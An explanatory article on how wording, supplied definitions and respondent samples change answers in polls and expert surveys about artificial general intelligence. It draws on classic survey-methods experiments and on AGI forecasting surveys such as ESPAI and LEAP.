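# How question wording and supplied definitions change the answers in polls about artificial general intelligence

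## What does a poll about AGI ask, and how can its wording change the answer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual work about as well as people do, or better. Researchers and polling organisations ask AI scientists, forecasters and the general public whether it exists yet and, if not, when it will. The answers vary a great deal with the wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give an example from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran for the third time in autumn 2023. They asked one random group of AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked another random group when machines would be able to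 do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that group's forecast reached 50% in 2116. The dates are about 70 years apart, even though the two descriptions look nearly equivalent because occupations consist of tasks.

A wording effect is any difference in answers caused by the phrasing of a question. Survey researchers were measuring wording effects by the 1940s, mostly with questions about politics, and most of what they learned applies to polls about AGI.

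### The parts of a question

Here is an invented question with the features that real ones tend to have:

> Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most office work at least as well as a typical person. Leaving cost aside, do any of today's chatbots amount to AGI? Yes / No / Not sure

A pollster can change six parts of a poll question about AGI, one at a time: the term, the definition, the systems covered, the tense, the condition and the answer choices.

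Replacing "AGI" with "human-level AI" in a poll can change the answers even if the definition stays the same. The definition fixes what counts, so the question is formally unchanged, but some respondents will skim the definition and answer from whatever the term brings to mind. "Human-level" prompts them to compare the AI with a person in a way that "AGI" doesn't.

If a poll doesn't define AGI, respondents have to use their own definitions. These can differ widely because, as Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI*, no agreed definition exists. People also interpret familiar political terms differently. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, cites research in which Americans took "big government" to mean four different things, including the welfare state and bureaucracy. When a poll does define AGI, a stricter definition can change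 the answer. If "most office work" becomes "all office work", or "a typical person" becomes "the best specialist", someone can move from yes to no without changing their mind about what a chatbot can do.

The phrase "today's chatbots" directs respondents to products they may have used, while "any AI system" would also include unreleased models, robots and teams of AI agents that most people have never seen at work. Older polls on trust show how much answers can depend on what the question names. In surveys that Smith cites, 46% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in "colleges" but 29% in "professors", and 48% in "the military" but 21% in "military leaders".

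Answering a question about the future takes different knowledge from answering one about the present. People asked "do any of today's chatbots amount to AGI?" can all look at the same chatbots, so much of their disagreement will be about what counts as AGI. People asked "will any chatbot amount to AGI by 2035?" also need a view on how fast the technology will improve. As a result, they can give opposite answers even if they agree completely about the definition, or the same answer even if they don't.

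A condition such as "leaving cost aside" removes a reason for saying no. Without it, a respondent who thinks that chatbots are good enough but too expensive could justifiably refuse the label. Grace and colleagues used several similar conditions. They told respondents to ignore the parts of a job where being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. For the question about tasks, they also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

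The answer choices can also affect the result. Without a "not sure" option, undecided people must choose one of the other answers. Replacing "yes" and "no" with "AGI" and "a narrower kind of AI" may also change how the answers divide. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites a review which concluded that people choose an alternative more often when it stands alone in a yes/no question than when it appears beside a competing alternative. The paper also cites research that found little or no difference, so the size of this effect in an AGI poll can't be assumed without testing.

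### How a person arrives at an answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by the psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, gives the usual account of how people answer survey questions. People understand the question (comprehension), recall something relevant (retrieval), form a judgment and choose an answer (response). Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller operations within each step.

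Understanding a question includes paying attention to the instructions, working out what information the pollster wants and linking the key words to concepts. The term, the definition, the systems, the tense and the conditions in a question all affect this step first. Grammar alone can give a question two meanings. The review repeats an example from the book, "When did Lydia tell Emily the telephone would be fixed?", which could be about the time of the conversation or of the repair. A poll question such as "When will experts say that AGI arrived?" would be ambiguous in the same way.

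People who don't recognise a term in a poll look for clues to its meaning in the surrounding questions. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) describe their experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because the second group took it for an anti-inflation measure. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, support was 8.8%. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, wording that made the issue clear removed the block's influence. "AGI" may be about as unclear to much of the public as the Monetary Control Bill was. If so, a block of questions about job losses or chatbots' mistakes just before it could determine what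 people take the term to mean, and a supplied definition should weaken that influence.

Respondents next recall some, but not all, of what they believe about the subject. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe this retrieval as a kind of sampling that over-represents the beliefs that come to mind most easily. The systems named in the question matter a good deal here. "Today's chatbots" might remind someone of a wrong answer from last week, while "the most advanced AI" might remind them of a headline about a mathematical proof. Both memories are real evidence about AI, but they pull the answer in opposite directions.

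To reach a judgment, the respondent has to weigh and combine these memories and compare them with a standard. A definition that mentions "the best specialist" supplies a much higher standard than one that mentions "a typical person". A question about the future also requires the respondent to extrapolate. Someone who already believes, for example, that "chatbots only imitate thinking" can skip most of these steps and answer from that belief.

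In the last step, the respondent fits their judgment to the options offered. A person who thinks chatbots meet the definition when writing reports but not when running a project has no obvious box to tick in the sample question. People also change their answers to match what they said earlier or to make a good impression. An AI researcher might hesitate to tick "yes" for fear of looking gullible.

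The four steps are a simplification. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected survey respondents to go through them superficially, since they have little time and often little interest. Thirty years later, Tourangeau (2018) judged in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* that the approach still produced useful research but needed supplements that deal with motivation and the social side of an interview. The steps are still a convenient way to ask which part of the response process a given change of wording affects.

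### How researchers test a wording

In a split-ballot experiment, the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question and compares the groups' answers. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, explains the logic with a drug trial. If patients decide whether to take a cholesterol drug, those with high cholesterol may choose it more often, so the groups would differ before treatment begins. Such a difference is called a confound, because it could produce the result instead of the treatment. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, apart from chance, so a gap in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions.

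When two separate polls use different terms, the wording may not be what makes their results differ. Suppose one organisation asks about "AGI" in March and gets 30% yes, and another asks about "human-level AI" in October and gets 45%. The term may explain the gap, but so may seven months of new models, a different way of recruiting respondents, or earlier questions in the interview. The ESPAI results show roughly how large these other effects can be. For machines that outdo people at every task, which Grace and colleagues call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the combined date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Within the 2023 survey, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. So the date of a survey or the make-up of its sample can change the answer by a decade or more, even when the milestone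 stays the same.

Pollsters could instead ask the same people both versions, but then the first answer affects the second. Krosnick notes that respondents may remember their first answer and stick to it. Or they may assume that the second question means something new, because people rarely ask the same thing twice in conversation. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski cite an experiment in which people rated how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The two ratings were more alike when the questions appeared in separate questionnaires than when they appeared side by side. Respondents who see "AGI" and "human-level AI" on the same page may likewise invent a distinction between them.

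Split ballots also have limits. They measure only the net shift in answers, so they miss the effect of a new wording that moves as many people towards yes as towards no. And when two versions differ in several places, random assignment shows that the changes together made a difference, but not which change was responsible.

### Forbidding, allowing and welfare

Donald Rugg published the best-known split-ballot result in 1941. Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that half of the sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Forbidding a speech means the same as not allowing it, yet 75% would not allow such speeches and only 54% would forbid them.

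Research of this kind then lapsed until Schuman and Presser (1977) resumed it in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* lists their experiments with the two verbs, published in a 1981 book, among the later studies that confirmed the asymmetry. Its size, however, varies widely. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, 32% would not allow marriages between blacks and whites, while 19% would forbid them. In the same survey, 35% would not allow a speech by an "admitted communist" and 34% would forbid it, a gap of only one point. Kamoen and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis that found a large average gap but also a large spread around it, with an occasional experiment showing the reverse.

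Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. The wording would then affect what people understand or recall. Later experiments suggest that it instead affects how they choose an answer. Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) found that respondents hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into the answer options. Someone who mildly dislikes anti-democratic speeches may answer no both to "allowing" and to "forbidding" them, because a yes to either verb sounds stronger than a no to the other. Holleman's account deserves more weight because it comes from experiments on the cause of the gap, while Rugg's experiment could show only that the gap existed.

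The contrast between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" is larger and far steadier. The General Social Survey names a series of areas and asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Since 1984 it has used different wordings for random parts of the sample. In 1985, 64.7% of those asked about "assistance to the poor" said the country spent too little, compared with 19.3% of those asked about "welfare". Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents, and found an average gap of 43.7 points. The gap was always between 38 and 47 points. AP-NORC (2020) reports 62% and 19% for 2014, nearly the same as in 1985.

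The same surveys tested other pairs, which make a useful corrective to the famous one:

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Average difference in "too little" (standard minus alternative, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
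| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

Some rewordings barely change the answers, and it isn't always easy to guess in advance which ones. For example, adding "armaments" to "defense" in a list didn't put people off, though it might well have.

In the 1987 article, Smith rejected the theory that spending on "welfare" gets less support than spending on the poor because the word is a code for race. Support for spending was about equally correlated with racial attitudes under both wordings. He concluded that "welfare" also evokes waste and bureaucracy. In the 1984 data, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to call their own taxes too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were, if anything, less likely to. This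 evidence is indirect, since Smith had no questions about government waste, and the link between welfare and taxes vanished in the 1985 data, which he treated as an outlier. If he was right, the word affects how people understand the question and what they recall, well before the stage where Holleman located the forbid/allow effect.

The effect also depends on the particular phrases and questions. YouGov, a polling company, asked half of its respondents about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", and the answers did not differ significantly. Those questions were about the people who receive benefits and how well the programmes run. Both phrases also name a government programme, whereas "assistance to the poor" names the people it helps. These differences may be why the old gap did not reappear, though the experiment can't establish this.

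### Framing effects and changes of meaning

Wording can change a poll's answers in two ways. A framing effect occurs when two questions about the same fact or event get different answers. A change of meaning occurs when the answers differ because the questions are about different facts or events. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether one person with fixed, consistent beliefs could give both answers.

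In ESPAI, forecasts changed with the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance that a milestone would be reached within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (fixed-years questions). They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probabilities questions). Both halves saw the same definition of HLMI, but the fixed-years answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities answers implied a 50% chance after 17. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a 50% chance within 17 years means at least a 50% chance within 20, while the fixed-years forecast puts the chance at 20 years below 50%.

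Replacing "dealing with drug addiction" with "drug rehabilitation" changes the meaning of a poll question. Rehabilitation is one way of dealing with addiction, and policing is another. A voter who wants more police and fewer clinics can say without contradiction that the country spends too little on dealing with drug addiction and too much on drug rehabilitation. Smith cites a study that fits this reading, which found a larger gap between answers to the two phrases among conservative groups.

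Replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" falls somewhere between changing only a question's wording and changing its meaning. Both phrases refer to public help for people with little money, and Smith thought the swap did not obviously change the meaning of the question. But if "welfare" makes people think of a wasteful bureaucracy and "the poor" makes them think of hungry families, people who hear the two versions are to some extent evaluating different things.

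With AGI questions, it is often even harder to tell whether two wordings ask about the same thing. Welfare programmes exist and have budgets that a respondent could look up, but "AGI" has no settled meaning against which to check whether two wordings describe the same event. Suppose a split-ballot experiment finds that more people say yes to "human-level AI" than to "AGI". For a respondent who uses the terms as synonyms, any difference would be a framing effect. Another respondent may think that AGI must be able to learn an unfamiliar job from scratch and that human-level AI need not, in which case the two questions have different correct answers. The reported gap combines both kinds of respondent. Definitions help, but they don't always resolve the problem. Grace and colleagues defined both tasks and occupations and still could not say whether their 70-year gap was a framing effect, because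 it is debatable how tasks and occupations relate.

Grace and colleagues did not know whether the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities answers were more accurate, so they combined them with equal weight. This is reasonable when both sets of answers estimate when the same event will happen. If two wordings describe different events, both dates may be sound, but their average is not a forecast of either event.

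## What happens when a poll supplies a definition?

Pollsters define a term so that everyone answers the same question. A definition of AGI changes the meaning of the question for respondents who use the term differently, and makes no difference to the rest. The size of the overall effect depends on how much people's concepts of AGI vary, and on whether they read and use the definition.

### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

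AI researchers have no shared definition of intelligence, although they agree on more of it than one might expect. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers which of ten criteria were relevant to their own use of the word, and which they thought were missing from current systems based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They recruited through mailing lists and social media between November 2024 and January 2025, and mostly reached academics, in fields from machine learning to neuroscience.

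| Criterion | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in current LLM-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

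Of the researchers, 29% agreed that the LLM-based systems of the time were intelligent. When they judged a list of animals and machines, more of them called ants intelligent than called these systems intelligent.

Respondents at different career stages chose much the same criteria for intelligence, but about 56% of students called the systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. They must have differed mostly about whether the systems met the criteria, or about how well a system would have to meet them. A poll that defined intelligence as "generalization, adaptability and reasoning" would not resolve that disagreement. One respondent might accept a working computer program as proof of reasoning, and another might dismiss it as recombined training data. To settle what counts, the definition would also have to say how well a system must show each ability.

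Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many left just after the background questions, when the survey turned to intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers struggle to specify what they mean by "intelligence". They may be right, but people also abandon surveys on any subject at the first demanding question.

### Experiments with official definitions

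The effect of a definition is easiest to measure when a question has a correct answer. Many government survey questions do, because statistical agencies publish exact definitions of words like "job", "bedroom" and "furniture". Under the strictest rules, interviewers may not explain these words. If a respondent asks for help, the interviewer replies with something like "Whatever it means to you", so that everyone hears the same script.

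In *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober describe a laboratory test of this rule. Their 1997 article is the better-known account of the test. Interviewers from the US Census Bureau made 43 calls and asked 12 questions from government surveys. The respondents answered on behalf of invented people, using floor plans, receipts and short texts, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. Some floor plans showed a small room with a toilet and a sink, which clearly counts. Others showed a room with only one fixture, which doesn't count because the official definition requires two.

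In the straightforward cases, respondents were right about 97% of the time when interviewers kept to the script and 98% when they could explain the terms. In the complicated cases, the figures were 28% and 87%. Allowing explanations lengthened the median interview from 3.4 minutes to 11.5.

The way the interviewer gave the definition also mattered. A 2005 review, Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, reports a comparison of five styles of interviewing with the same kind of invented cases:

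| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers in complicated cases |
|---|---|
| Explain nothing | 28% |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55% |
| Read out the definition, asked or unasked | 66% |
| Explain in their own words, asked or unasked | 87% |

Respondents often failed to ask for help that they needed, which is why the unrequested explanations were so useful.

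Half of the laboratory cases were complicated by design, and real life might be simpler. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore interviewed 227 Americans about their own homes and purchases. The first interview was strictly scripted. About a week later, a different interviewer asked the same ten questions again, either following the script or free to explain the questions. Respondents changed 11% of their answers when the second interview was also scripted and 22% when the interviewer could explain.

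The changes brought answers closer to the official definitions. When people listed the purchases behind a "yes", 57% of the items fitted the definitions in the scripted interviews, compared with 95% in the interviews where interviewers could explain the definitions. Many respondents had, for example, counted beer or wine under "whiskey or other liquors", or a phone bill as a telephone purchase. The interviewers who could explain had also warned people that official definitions might differ from their own, so the warning may account for some of the improvement. This sample was small, but West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, also found better answers in a national face-to-face survey.

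People can misunderstand a term in a question and still answer correctly. In a study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad, described in the 2005 review, 125 people answered questions about tobacco, filled out a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they had taken the terms to mean, and then answered the original questions again with standard definitions attached. Their interpretations differed from the standard definitions on at least one feature 59% of the time. In those cases they changed their answer 45% of the time, so the difference was often harmless, as when someone who has never used tobacco answers correctly without knowing whether cigars count.

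Even the question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" meant different things to different people. Some included cigars or marijuana, and others left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves or had taken only a puff from. About 10% gave an answer that misclassified them as smokers or non-smokers. A later article on the smoking interviews, *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, reports that 12% changed their answer when given a definition. The definition may not explain all of these changes, since 11% of answers in the household survey changed when the questions were simply repeated. The article also found that some interviewers' explanations failed, and that a few seemed to make understanding worse.

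### Why respondents pass over a definition

Most AI polls run online, with no interviewer to notice that a respondent is confused. *Increasing Respondents' Use of Definitions in Web Surveys* (Peytchev et al., 2010) compared definitions that were always on the screen with definitions that appeared only when the respondent moved the mouse over a term. *Clarification features*, a draft chapter on survey methods, reports that among 2,481 respondents to a survey about food and health, 60.7% used the always-visible definitions and 35.6% used the hidden ones. It also reports that, compared with no definitions, the always-visible ones changed the pattern of answers on four of eight questions, and the hidden ones on two.

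Some respondents don't read a printed definition, so it changes fewer answers than it would if everybody did. Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Peytchev and colleagues gave some respondents practice questions meant to encourage the use of definitions, and those respondents then asked for definitions less often, perhaps because the practice had shown them how much effort it took. Giving people a reason to read the definition may work better. In a laboratory experiment that Conrad and Schober review, people clicked for a definition in 83% of complicated cases when they were told to do so to be sure of understanding correctly, but in only 23% when they were told just that definitions were available.

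Where the definition appears may also matter, because people who read it after the question may already have decided what the question means. An experiment with 913 members of a US web panel found some evidence for putting clarifying instructions before the question.

Definitions that contradict everyday usage are also harder to get across. Respondents have little reason to suspect that a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning, as Conrad and Schober point out, and misunderstanding it has no consequences for them. *Clarification features* describes web experiments in which people asked for definitions of technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid" far more often than for definitions of ordinary ones such as "vegetables", although they can also be wrong about whether potatoes count as vegetables.

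A respondent who reads an unusual definition still has to override the habit of using the term's ordinary meaning. *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification* (Spiegelman and Conrad, 2025) reports a web experiment with 1,014 people that used a definition of watching television that excluded anything streamed or recorded. Someone who spent every evening streaming drama series would have to report zero hours of television, but could easily skim the definition, or read it and count those evenings anyway. Definitions still brought answers closer to the intended meaning, so many respondents must have followed them. They worked best when a short written version was paired with a spoken one in different words.

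Much of the public sees "AGI" as a technical term, which should make people more willing to look at a definition. But many AI researchers have used the term for years and have firm views about what it should mean, so they may be more inclined than the public to keep their own definition, especially if they think the pollster's is wrong. Definitions of AGI also tend to contain ordinary words, such as "task", "human" and "intelligence", that hardly anyone would think of looking up.

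### Definitions in polls about AI

Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, gave American adults a definition of AGI and asked how strongly they agreed that it is possible to build AGI, that people should build it, and that an AGI should have the same rights as a human being. Agreement that AGI is possible rose between 2021 and 2023, and people rejected equal rights more firmly. Support for building AGI stayed weakly positive.

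Because respondents were given a definition, these changes are less likely to come from a shift in what people meant by "AGI", a real danger in a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Such a shift could still have played a part, since some respondents will have skipped the definition. Jones and Skiena also had to change where they found respondents, because Google closed the survey service they had used in 2021. They recruited the 2023 respondents through another company, Prolific, and a definition can't correct for any difference between the people on the two platforms.

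In a 2025 survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would yield AGI. Højer and colleagues describe the target in that survey as "general-purpose intelligence matching that of humans". If respondents saw that description when they answered, they were all judging the same demanding goal. If they saw only the term "AGI", some may have pictured a machine that can do office work and others a machine that learns as flexibly as a child. The 76% would then reflect both doubts about the technology and high standards for what counts as AGI, in unknown proportions.

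Respondents who agree on a definition of AGI could still differ about what "current methods" covers. Someone who counts only larger models trained on more text will be more sceptical than someone who also includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and teams of AI agents. The result doesn't conflict with Jones and Skiena's, because a person can consistently believe that AGI is possible and that scaling won't produce it.

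A definition can also change what a question measures. In April 2023, Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) asked 2,203 US adults how much they had seen, read or heard about artificial general intelligence, and explained the term within the question. Someone who had never met the term could therefore truthfully report having heard a lot about the idea, from films or from news about chatbots. The same question without the explanation would measure whether people recognise the term, so answers to the two versions aren't interchangeable.

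*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys about AI in general, each of about 1,500 people in Switzerland, from early 2022 and summer 2023. Respondents judged whether it was acceptable for AI to make decisions such as granting a loan or releasing a prisoner. They first received a definition of AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, with examples such as Alexa and facial recognition. The definition covered only "those AI systems that are in use today and their obvious further developments" and excluded "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

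Across the decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. Baumann and colleagues doubt that their definition kept every respondent thinking about present systems. They write that worried respondents may have been imagining a more autonomous general intelligence, and that the shift may partly reflect a change in what the public understands by "AI". They also acknowledge that calling advanced systems "unrealistic" may have discouraged people from admitting to fears about them.

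Respondents who followed the definition exactly could also have changed their answers, because the same wording described different systems in each survey. "In use today" referred to the systems of early 2022 in the first survey and to those of summer 2023, including ChatGPT, in the second. By then, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT. A poll that tracks opinion about "today's most advanced AI" has the same weakness, which is very serious when the technology changes every few months.

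### What follows for AGI

A split-ballot experiment could measure how defining AGI changes the answers by showing some respondents a definition and others only the term, but there is no well-known experiment of this kind. As recently as 2025, Baumann and colleagues suggested that future studies vary the definition of AI or let respondents use their own.

The closest evidence compares one definition with another. In *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe thought that different definitions did not explain why the American public's forecasts differed from those of AI researchers, partly because the public had given similar forecasts in a 2017 pilot that used the researchers' definition. This is some reason to doubt that definitions always matter, but the pilot used a separate sample from an online marketplace, and a difference between the samples could have hidden an effect.

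The experiments on housing, purchases and smoking suggest that a definition matters most in complicated cases. In the laboratory, supplying one made almost no difference to answers about straightforward cases and a huge difference to answers about complicated ones. Twenty years ago, "Does AGI exist?" was a straightforward case because no system came close under any common definition, so people with quite different concepts of AGI could all say no. Today's systems solve famous mathematical problems and do long software tasks, but they still make errors that a competent person would not. Whether they qualify as AGI depends on which tasks count and how reliably a system must do them. The question has become a complicated case, so a definition probably affects the answers more than it once did.

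The size of the effect is much harder to predict. The figures of 28% and 87% come from cases that researchers designed to be confusing, with interviewers available to explain, so a line of small print in an online poll is unlikely to have a similar effect. The smoking study is a better guide to ordinary conditions, and in that study most differences in meaning did not change the answer. This research also doesn't show whether a definition would produce more or fewer yes answers. A lenient definition would presumably lead some people with demanding concepts of AGI to switch to yes, while a strict one would lead some people with looser concepts to switch to no.

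Unlike "AGI", "half bathroom" also has an official definition. Conrad and Schober could call an answer correct when it matched the agency's definition, because the agency wanted to count exactly the rooms that fit it. In a poll about AGI, an answer that matches the supplied definition is correct only in the sense that the respondent followed the pollster's instructions.

### The case for and against defining AGI

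The main reason to supply a definition is to make answers comparable. Suppose a poll leaves AGI undefined, and 40% of engineers and 20% of teachers say that it exists. The engineers may know more about AI, or they may have a less demanding idea of AGI. A definition that both groups follow removes the second explanation. Readers also know what the respondents were judging, so they can disagree with the definition without guessing at it. When a poll doesn't define the term, respondents use their own definitions, which readers can't see, so leaving it undefined doesn't make the poll neutral.

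A drawback of supplying a definition is that it replaces the respondent's concept of AGI with the pollster's. Højer and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI had tied a definition of AGI to profits. If a poll adopted such a definition and an AI company then earned the required sum, a respondent could correctly answer that AGI exists while believing that the company's product has no general intelligence. A headline reading "Most people say AGI is here" would misrepresent that respondent, even though the poll measured what the pollster intended.

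Definitions can also push opinions in a particular direction. Conrad and Schober thought it unclear whether pollsters could explain the terms in attitude questions without biasing the answers. In a later experiment with professional interviewers, explanations improved comprehension about equally for opinion and factual questions, but better comprehension doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer. "A machine that can replace any worker" and "a machine that can help with any job" might describe the same system, but they would probably get different answers to "Should companies build AGI?" Some researchers avoid the associations of "AGI" by using another term, as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did in their survey of experts, but the new term also needs a definition.

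Whether to define AGI in a poll should depend on what the pollster wants to know. The case for a definition is much stronger when the poll asks whether AI has reached a certain level of ability, or when it will, because without one the answers won't all refer to the same level. But a definition defeats the purpose of a poll meant to learn how people use the term "AGI", or how they react when a politician or company uses it.

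The smoking researchers first let people answer using their own concepts and asked what those concepts were. They then supplied the official definition and repeated the question. A poll about AGI could do the same, although respondents who had already said that AGI exists might be reluctant to change their answer.

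## How much does a stricter definition move the answer?

A stricter definition of AGI usually produces a later forecast, sometimes by decades. In a 2018 survey of AI conference attendees, the median forecast was 25 years until AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and 50 years until it could do 99%. Few comparisons are this direct, because most surveys used a single definition. They were also run in different years with different kinds of respondents, so differences in definition may explain only part of the gap between their forecasts.

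### What a definition can require

A definition of AGI combines several requirements, and a pollster can tighten one while leaving the rest alone.

Definitions differ in the share of human work that the AI must be able to do. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", would have associated the survey with particular groups or opinions, and because "human-level" intelligence provoked resistance. They later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could do hundreds of specialised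 office jobs but couldn't drive, cook or clean might meet the first definition but not the second. ESPAI uses the name HLMI for a much more demanding milestone, which covers every task.

Definitions also differ in whom the AI has to match. One of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed replied that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of the American public used the median human. A 2019 survey, reported by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used "the median human paid to do that task". The median human can't perform surgery at all, so a machine with a little surgical skill would beat them, but the paid-human standard compares it with the median surgeon, who is much harder to match. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, uses a stricter standard still,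 in which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

LEAP's definition excludes physical work, such as bricklaying and nursing care. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also counts only cognitive tasks. ESPAI's "every task" does not exclude physical work. ESPAI also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP allows them to cost up to five times as much and Müller and Bostrom set no cost limit.

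Finally, a definition can require that an AI be made public or sold, rather than only that a company could build it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some of ESPAI's narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, they changed the condition from "feasible" to "achieved and made public". "Feasible" had meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A laboratory may choose not to, or may keep the result to itself. For example, Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, a case some panelists cite in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A withheld model could meet every requirement of LEAP's definition of AGI except commercial availability.

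### Why the surveys' dates don't follow strictness

The main surveys combine these requirements in different ways. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 ESPAI forecast as 45 years.

| Survey | What the AI must do | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 170 experts from four groups | 2040 |
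| ESPAI, 2016 | Without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 352 machine learning researchers | 2061 |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Outdo today's median human at almost all tasks that are economically relevant today | 2,000 US adults | 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Collectively outdo the median human paid for each task, at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 289 machine learning researchers | 2060 |
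| ESPAI, 2023 | As in 2016 | AI researchers | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Be better than humans at every cognitive task | Participants in an online forecasting survey | 2030 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Outdo the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation; be on sale; cost at most five times as much as human labour | AI experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

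Stricter definitions don't always come with later dates. ESPAI's definition is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues used in 2019, yet the researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 expected their milestone 13 years earlier than the 2019 researchers expected theirs. A stricter definition can't explain an earlier date, so either researchers' beliefs had changed by 2023 or the two surveys reached different kinds of researchers.

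Zhang and colleagues applied the same logic to the narrower milestones. Although "achieved and made public" is harder to satisfy than "feasible", their respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds moved from 2020 to 2022, which could reflect either greater pessimism or the stricter condition.

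The choice of respondents can matter as much as the year. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that asked about HLMI. The median date was 2065 among AI researchers, 2061 among engineers and roboticists, and 2039 among people who had read an online article about a poker-playing AI. The AI Futures Project's early date also comes from an unusual group, forecasters whose expectations its post describes as "fairly aggressive".

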